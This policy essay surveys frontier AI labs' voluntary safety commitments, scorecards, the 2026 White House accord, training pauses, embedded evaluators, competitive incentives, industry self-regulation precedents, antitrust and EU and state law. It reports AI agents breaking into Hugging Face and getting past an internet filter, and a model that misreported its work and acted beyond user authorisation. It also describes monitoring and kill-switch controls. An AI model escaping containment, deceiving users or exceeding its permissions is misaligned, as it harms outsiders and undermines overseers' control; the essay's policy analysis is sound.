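In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI was not among them. The companies promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
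- protect their model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- report what their models can and cannot do;
- research the risks to society;
- apply AI to large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments were to last until laws covering the same issues took effect. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so it did not cover the newest model of a company slightly behind the leader. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Neither version included a way to check whether companies had complied.

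At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, made more specific commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. The commitments did a lot to make safety frameworks standard at frontier labs. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could keep its promise by choosing a high threshold or raising it later.

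### What the scores measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on the 2023 promises. It breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

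The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, then Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta got 67 percent, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

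The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. This promise matters more than most because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's filters or monitoring.

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A lab can therefore score zero despite excellent security if it discloses nothing, or get full marks for publishing a good policy that it ignores. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of a lab's defences would help a thief. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything, since a company that would have tested its models anyway earns the same point as one that started because of the White House.

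Some of the high marks also mean little. The companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those without such models passed automatically. Meta's partnership with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies received credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct conflicted with those steps, because the promise was worded too vaguely to support a stricter test.

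Regular scorecards have similar limits. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from the index's December 2025 edition, gives Anthropic a point for saying how it acquires training data, based on a passage in a model's documentation that lists public web pages, licensed data, paid contractors and users who had opted in. A developer with worse data could earn the same point by describing that data just as clearly.

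The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to grading safety itself. A panel of experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment and planning for loss of control. In the December 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+ overall or better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it has a stake in the result, and the panel still depends heavily on what companies disclose.

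OpenAI ranked first in the White House study, but its agents broke into Hugging Face. These facts are compatible because the study looked at documents from 2024, while the breach came from how staff ran a test in 2026. The scores would have suggested that OpenAI was the least likely lab to have the year's worst containment failure.

### The accord of September 2026

The accord that five frontier labs and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

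1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

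The third layer is the main advance on 2023, when nobody outside the companies had the job of checking. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and write the standards themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body for early 2027. If an auditor finds that a lab's monitoring has failed, the report goes to the lab's own board. None of the four layers imposes fines or requires labs to publish the findings or stop training.

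*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". A moral duty can have some force when the public can see a breach. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments state exactly what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and let the public verify it. The accord calls for "robust" controls but does not define the word. If a model hacks an outsider, its developer has plainly failed to prevent what it promised to. But a lab with weak monitoring and a lenient auditor could go years without a visible breach.

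Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step". That description is reasonable, because the accord commits Meta and xAI to outside checks of a kind that Anthropic had proposed for the industry only weeks before. According to the text quoted by The Western Journal, lawmakers may later have good reason to make these controls compulsory. Supporters of a statute can quote that passage, but it doesn't commit any company to supporting a particular bill.

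### Promises the labs loosened

OpenAI's 2025 revision added an exception that lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public announcement should alert outsiders to any change, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

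Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by pledging in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a new version built around published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

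The case for such a condition is that a pause by one lab may protect nobody. If four labs are training equally dangerous models and the most careful one stops, the public still faces the danger from the other three, and the lab that stopped has less money and influence to improve them. A company is also likely to break a promise it would be foolish to keep when that promise is needed, so replacing it with one the company means to keep can be more honest.

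On the other hand, Anthropic's old pledge to pause was most valuable in a close race, which is the situation the new policy exempts. A lab with a comfortable lead gives up little by pausing, so few people would have doubted that it could. Through the pledge, Anthropic told the public that it would pause even when doing so hurt the company. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which made no exception for a close race.

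Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This may well be sincere, but it is weaker than the old pledge because it depends on the company's leaders changing their minds rather than on specific safeguards being absent. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to think he would recognise such a situation, or stop if he did.

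### Pauses and models held back

The labs had loosened their promises, but in the second half of 2026 they held back more work than their written policies clearly required.

| Announced (2026) | What the lab held back | Stated reason | Position at the start of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | To secure its research systems after the Hugging Face breach and the early results on Astra | Ended |
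| August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | To gather more evidence of alignment and test its safeguards | Restarted on 28 August |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had got past a filter on its internet access | Ended after 11 days |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception, and actions beyond what users had authorised | Not released |
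| November | Anthropic: its next training run, by at least six weeks | To improve security | Still in force |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pauses to the Hugging Face incident and to evidence that Astra might be Critical. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI said it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own standards.

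Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the changes took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research. The new monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Programs inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a serious security breach and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for eleven days before an alert led staff to stop them.

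OpenAI stopped training again after the escape of 20 September. By November, it had built what it calls a control room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The switch is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own.

The pauses were short, however. OpenAI began releasing Astra 16 days after it announced the first pause, and the two pauses with a published length add up to 25 days. That is long enough to fix a faulty network but probably not to solve a problem in how models learn. OpenAI also acted after its agents had harmed another company and while politicians were watching. In late September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. A company may behave less well once that kind of scrutiny has passed.

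GPT-6.1 Astra is a more complicated case because OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Customers don't want an assistant that does either. Altman put the decision down to the normal course of business. The previous Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base, so it had not wasted most of its investment.

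The decision still has some value as evidence, because a rival with weaker standards might have released the model and patched it later, and OpenAI publicly chose not to. But the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a popular model that its safety staff feared was dangerous.

Anthropic's delay is the best example of restraint without a crisis. Amodei announced it on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. The National reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic alone will make that judgment. It has also adopted a 14-day waiting rule, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait before using a new frontier model to train later ones. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were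 up about 8 percent on the day of the announcement, although AI shares had been volatile for many reasons.

The safety frameworks explain only part of this record. OpenAI's August pauses resulted partly from its framework's Critical threshold. But the framework's thresholds cover a model's capabilities, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior. Its staff and executives made that decision on their own judgment, with no published rule on how much deception was acceptable.

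OpenAI has been trying to turn such judgments into a procedure. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation is based on the safety case used in aviation and nuclear power, in which the operator sets out evidence that a system is safe enough and others look for flaws in the argument. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make the argument as rigorous for AI as for an aircraft. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

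Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them in full, but not enough for a much more capable model. Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run. He would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the approvers. He would also count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. A lab that records only successful escapes may mistake effective safeguards for good behavior by its models.

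### Evaluators inside the labs

All of these decisions depended on information that the labs collected about themselves. On 12 September Amodei proposed that every frontier lab host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a lab with access close to that of an employee. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

In February, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR objected to the evidence, which did not mean it thought the risk was high. Someone who had read only Anthropic's report would have had trouble making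 the same objection as confidently, because some of the material was private.

Negotiations over the new arrangement were difficult. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since details of how a lab trains a model can be valuable to a competitor as well as essential to judging whether the model is safe. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

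On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six may not see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other labs could leak the architecture, but says it will try to share it when the need is great enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR has also closed the team off from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's findings.

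METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing what was removed.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is currently in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

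Security specialists disagree about the value of Anthropic's programme to give independent researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls it exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The evaluators have to read the lab's risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests, and he expects them to miss whatever they don't have time to reach. Given the size of Anthropic's staff, each evaluator would have to keep up with the work of nearly 900 people. Krell would judge the programme by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

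Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a public body that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can tell the public that a training run looks dangerous but can't stop it. No law requires Anthropic to let the team stay. The labs also choose their evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to independence. An organisation that hopes for access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, even if it takes no money from the lab.

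METR had set out its own conditions the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews could help with the fears that employees took anonymously to the press in November, because an evaluator who already knows the lab's systems can check claims that a reporter can't. Timely publication matters because a lab may finish training one model and start on the next while its evaluators are still writing.

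Much less is public about what OpenAI has done. The outside investigation of the July attack came before Altman's pledge and fell well short of employee-like access. OpenAI does not appear to have since announced an arrangement like the one METR has at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who had welcomed both companies' commitments, wrote after Amodei's November essay that the promise of employee-like access had not entirely survived. He does not accuse the labs of bad faith, and he thinks they are doing some good by letting evaluators in. But he argues that even a lab with no wrongdoing to hide must protect its intellectual property, which makes full access expensive and annoying.

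## Why competition weakens voluntary commitments, and what has held them elsewhere

Economic theory gives two reasons to expect the labs' voluntary restraint to be fragile. A lab pays for only part of the harm it may cause, and a lab that holds back alone falls behind its rivals. The examples that follow use invented numbers to illustrate each reason.

### Harm that falls on others

Suppose a lab would earn $2 billion by releasing a model, and the release carries a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but if the lab would pay for only 5 percent of any damage, its own expected cost is $0.5 billion. The lab releases the model because it expects to gain $1.5 billion, although society as a whole, including the lab, can expect to lose $8 billion.

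This can happen even if nobody at the lab is reckless or misinformed. Its executives could agree with their critics about the 1 percent and still make more money by releasing. The lab would break even only if it had to pay 20 percent of the damage, or $200 billion, which few companies could raise.

The example leaves out what the model is worth to its users. If they gained $9 billion beyond what they paid, releasing the model would be slightly better for society than holding it back. And if the probability of harm were below 0.2 percent, the lab's earnings alone would exceed the expected damage. People who think the danger is exaggerated can therefore accept the arithmetic but dispute the 1 percent figure.

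### Two labs, one choice

Suppose two labs each have a risky new model and must decide whether to hold it back or release it. Higher numbers are better, and Lab A's result comes first.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If Lab B releases, Lab A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by holding back. Whatever Lab B does, Lab A does better by releasing, and the same is true for Lab B. So both release and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios used the term for the labs' position. A promise to hold back does not help, because each lab gains by breaking it even if it is certain the other will keep its word.

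The game changes if a disaster would also hurt the lab that releases. Suppose this lowers the value of releasing alone to 2.5. If Lab B holds back, Lab A now prefers to hold back as well, since that is worth 3. If Lab B releases, Lab A still prefers to release. Each lab wants to do what the other does, so each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

That trust has to be fairly strong. If *p* is the chance that Lab B holds back, Lab A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from releasing, so holding back is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. More labs make this harder. If there are five labs and a single release removes the benefit of holding back for the rest, Lab A needs all four of the others to hold back. If each is independently 90 percent likely to do so, the chance that all four will is about 66 percent, just below the two-thirds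 needed. Verification could raise that chance by letting each lab see what the others are doing.

Labs also face this choice repeatedly, which can make promises hold even in the prisoner's dilemma. A lab that releases alone gains 1 today, but if its rival stops cooperating afterwards, it loses 1 in every later round, so a patient lab would keep its promise. This reasoning fails if the lab thinks one lead could be decisive, for instance because its model would start building better successors. Its rival would then have no later round in which to punish it.

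### Which game the labs are in

Some of what the labs say fits the second game. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a lab prepared to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors verifiably do the same. OpenAI's charter goes further, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to advanced AI first, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on cooperation between labs.

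Such offers are weak evidence, however, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would make them too. It also prefers a joint halt to a race, and it could cheat if the others stopped. Better evidence would be how a lab acts once it knows that its rivals are holding back. If it still released, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Investigators could also check internal papers from past releases to see whether executives worried more about a rival's launch date or about harm to their own company. Willingness to admit inspectors who could expose cheating is also some evidence that a lab doesn't plan to cheat, since one that did would resist them.

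The pauses of 2026 don't settle the question. Neither game gives reason to expect a lab to pause without assurances from its rivals. OpenAI did so in September, but its pause was too short to put much at risk.

Which game applies probably depends on the danger. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face mostly harms outsiders, so the first game fits better. A permanent loss of control would also harm the lab's own leaders and their families, so the second fits better, but only for leaders who believe it could happen. If the leaders of even one lab don't believe it, that is enough to make the others doubt that restraint is worthwhile. Verification would let the other labs see that this lab was racing ahead, but it would not stop that lab.

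According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That incentive works for faults that customers notice, such as an assistant lying about what it has done, but it does much less to protect people who aren't customers. Hugging Face had not chosen to use the OpenAI research model that attacked it, and consumers could not have punished OpenAI by refusing to buy the model, because it was never for sale.

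### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can reward good conduct as well as cause a race to the bottom. Many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody coordinates it.

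In the first game, releasing beats holding back by 1 whatever the rival does. Holding back becomes the better choice only if recruits and customers reward it with goodwill worth more than 1. Amodei's mechanism should therefore work best for practices that demand little of a lab and are easy to see. This fits the spread of safety frameworks, which OpenAI and Google published within a year of Anthropic's first one, and Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. The mechanism is much less likely to persuade a lab to give up its lead. Labs can also copy a rival's looser terms, as OpenAI's framework allows it to do.

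Critics reply that a lab has to race to set an example. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A careful lab that trains the best model gives every rival a reason to train a better one sooner. Its researchers and its investors' money also add to the field's total effort.

He believes that Anthropic has nonetheless made AI safer than it would otherwise have been, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. It would help to know how often rivals adopted a burdensome practice after Anthropic did, and how often they brought forward a training run in response to one of its models.

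### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, and the most often mentioned example is the American nuclear industry. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. One operator's accident had threatened all the others, and on the advice of a presidential panel, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979.

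INPO's inspection teams include staff from other operators. According to a presentation at CSIS, the industry helps develop the standards, but INPO decides on them. Its board consists of chief executives and other senior managers. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says an inspection leads to numerical grades, follow-up work and pressure from the rest of the industry, and affects the plant's insurance rates. The grades are confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but keeps the public from checking the grades.

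A federal law strengthens the operators' interest in one another's safety. If an accident at any plant causes damage beyond that plant's insurance, every reactor operator has to contribute to the compensation, up to a limit, so one operator's carelessness can cost the others money. The same law caps the industry's total liability, so it removes only part of the incentive problem.

INPO cannot close a plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that the institute had no legal authority over the companies running the plants and that the industry had not meant it to replace the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut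 down. INPO's pressure became effective after that order, when it pressed the owner's board hard and the company's top executives left within about a year.

American nuclear reactors became much more reliable over the two decades after Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how much of this was due to peer inspection by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident and operators had a financial reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns. The record supports the claim that peer inspection can work alongside a strong regulator, but it is little evidence of what peer inspection would achieve without one.

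After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission took INPO as a model for the oil industry. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care (Vidovic and Khanna 2011), a programme that began in the United States in 1989. Its members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with their neighbours. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such codes, finds that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy. The AI labs now have a similar reason to adopt such codes.

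For its first decade, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no outside inspectors and no real penalties for members that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' pollution with that of other chemical firms. The industry was getting cleaner, but members were improving more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

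Later estimates, which compared members' plants with similar plants of other firms, were also unfavourable to the programme. In several of them, air pollution at the members' plants, adjusted for output and toxicity, rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to the others. Over the same period, that measure was falling by an average of 6 percent a year across all plants, so the relative increase was equivalent to losing more than a year's average progress.

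The comparison is not a controlled experiment. Firms chose whether to join, and a firm with worsening problems may have had more reason to do so. But this possibility is itself a weakness of voluntary programmes. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, sets out three ways in which they fail:

- In adverse selection, the worst firms join because they need the good name most.
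- In moral hazard, firms relax once they have joined, because outsiders can't see how hard they are trying.
- In free riding, firms leave the work to others and still benefit when the industry's reputation improves.

Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, an Australian study of the programme, found similar collective-action problems there.

The industry replied that critics were judging an outdated programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. The later presidential commission on the oil spill was also more favourable than the studies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission counted chemicals among the industries that peer organisations had made safer. Both views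 may be partly true, since the whole industry did improve, but Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

### The conditions, checked against AI

The two cases differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure hurts the rest | Strongly | Partly | Partly |
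| Outsiders inspect each firm | Yes, on site | No | At Anthropic, and promised elsewhere |
| A poor result costs the firm something | Insurance rates and standing among peers | Very little | No fixed penalty |
| Members can share secrets safely | Mostly, since few compete | Partly | Hardly |
| Inspectors can measure safety | Fairly well | Fairly well, for pollution | Poorly |
| A regulator can stop the work | Yes | Yes, for breaches of the law | No federal regulator of frontier training |

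Chemical companies had a regulator and still gained little from their self-regulation programme. A regulator is therefore not enough to make self-regulation useful, and inspection and penalties also seem to matter.

AI comes closest to meeting the first two conditions. Bhardwaj calls the labs "hostages of one another", because a disaster at one could discredit the whole industry. The breach at Hugging Face supports him, since it led to calls to regulate every lab. But the labs are less exposed to one another's failures than the nuclear operators are. No law makes Anthropic pay for damage done by OpenAI's agents, and customers who lose faith in one lab can move to another. An accident may even help a rival known for being careful.

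Competition is a more serious difference. In 1979 most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices. Sharing a lesson about pumps did not help a competitor, and operators could often pass the cost of repairs on to customers. Frontier labs compete for the same customers and staff, so they guard the details an inspector needs. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem more than engineers visiting from a competing lab could, provided the labs trust the evaluators to keep secrets.

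INPO also collects reports of small failures, so that one plant can learn from another's near miss. Few organisations that use AI do this. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August 2026), an AI auditor describes a university whose chatbot had opened students' personal records unnecessarily. Engineers fixed the fault and made no official record of it. The case was harmless, but a second university with the same software would have had no way to learn from it.

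Inspectors must also know what a safe result looks like. A nuclear inspector can test whether a valve closes, and a chemical company can measure what leaves its chimney, but nobody can yet measure how likely a model is to resist correction. An AI institute could start with things that are easier to check, such as whether a test environment is closed and whether staff respond to alarms. Those checks would have been useful before the July attack.

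Bhardwaj concludes from the nuclear case that private coordination works only within a system of transparency, verification and public authority. He proposes that the labs evaluate one another's models before release, with the state as "a background enforcer". He also warns that the labs might use talk of safety to keep out smaller companies, which is the main concern of antitrust law.

### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

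The labs could escape this rivalry by agreeing to hold back together, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts use two tests. If competitors simply agree to limit output, they break the law automatically, however good their reasons. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, judges weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

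Safety has been a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its members should refuse to bid against one another because competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the labs have a better case. According to Clubic, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and so helps competition. This makes sense if the danger is real and any limit they agree on is no wider than necessary, but the labs would have to prove both in court.

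Antitrust law allows much of what an AI version of INPO would do. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety work with a 2014 policy under which companies may share technical information about cyber threats. By that standard, a lab could probably warn its rivals about a flaw that lets agents escape, and each lab may decide on its own to delay a model. The legal risk rises when labs discuss release dates, investment in training or the pace of development with each other. The proposal that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made on 22 November carries that risk. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can understand and monitor AI better. He has not said what the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

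Cooperating on safety has already exposed the labs to an antitrust lawsuit. In September, Amodei wrote that some conversations about safety would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself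 from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling did not decide whether there was an unlawful agreement.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The suspicion has some basis, because companies allowed to agree to slow down for safety could also agree to slow down to save money. European carmakers, for example, worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required, for which the European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

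The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many of them wanted guidance from the authorities on what labs may do. Federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors offered some, but the government withdrew them in December 2024. It had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department has invited labs to bring it their questions. With new guidance, labs would know when the government intends to sue, but the guidance would not bind consumers who bring their own cases.

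Antitrust law therefore does little to hinder inspections and shared warnings, but it is a large obstacle to a private agreement limiting the speed of AI development. A limit set by Congress would avoid most of this difficulty, because labs would not need an agreement with one another to obey a statute.

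## What the law already requires of frontier developers

Congress has set no such limit, but the European Union and three American states have laws aimed at frontier models. The duties in the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2025, and those in California's law since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. As of the start of December 2026, no other state appears to have enacted a comparable law.

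### The EU's AI Act

Every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has some basic duties, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could do widespread harm, for instance to public health or security. According to the law firm Steptoe, the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate others. The state laws start at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the stricter European rules but none of the American ones.

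A company with such a model must notify the European Commission, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It must test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

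A code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but under *Article 55* a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

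The safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must also send the Commission a report justifying each release, and normally have outside evaluators test the model. If a model's weights are stolen, or the model copies them out itself, the company must report it within five days. Each company still sets its own limit, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it must defend that limit to an authority with powers of its own.

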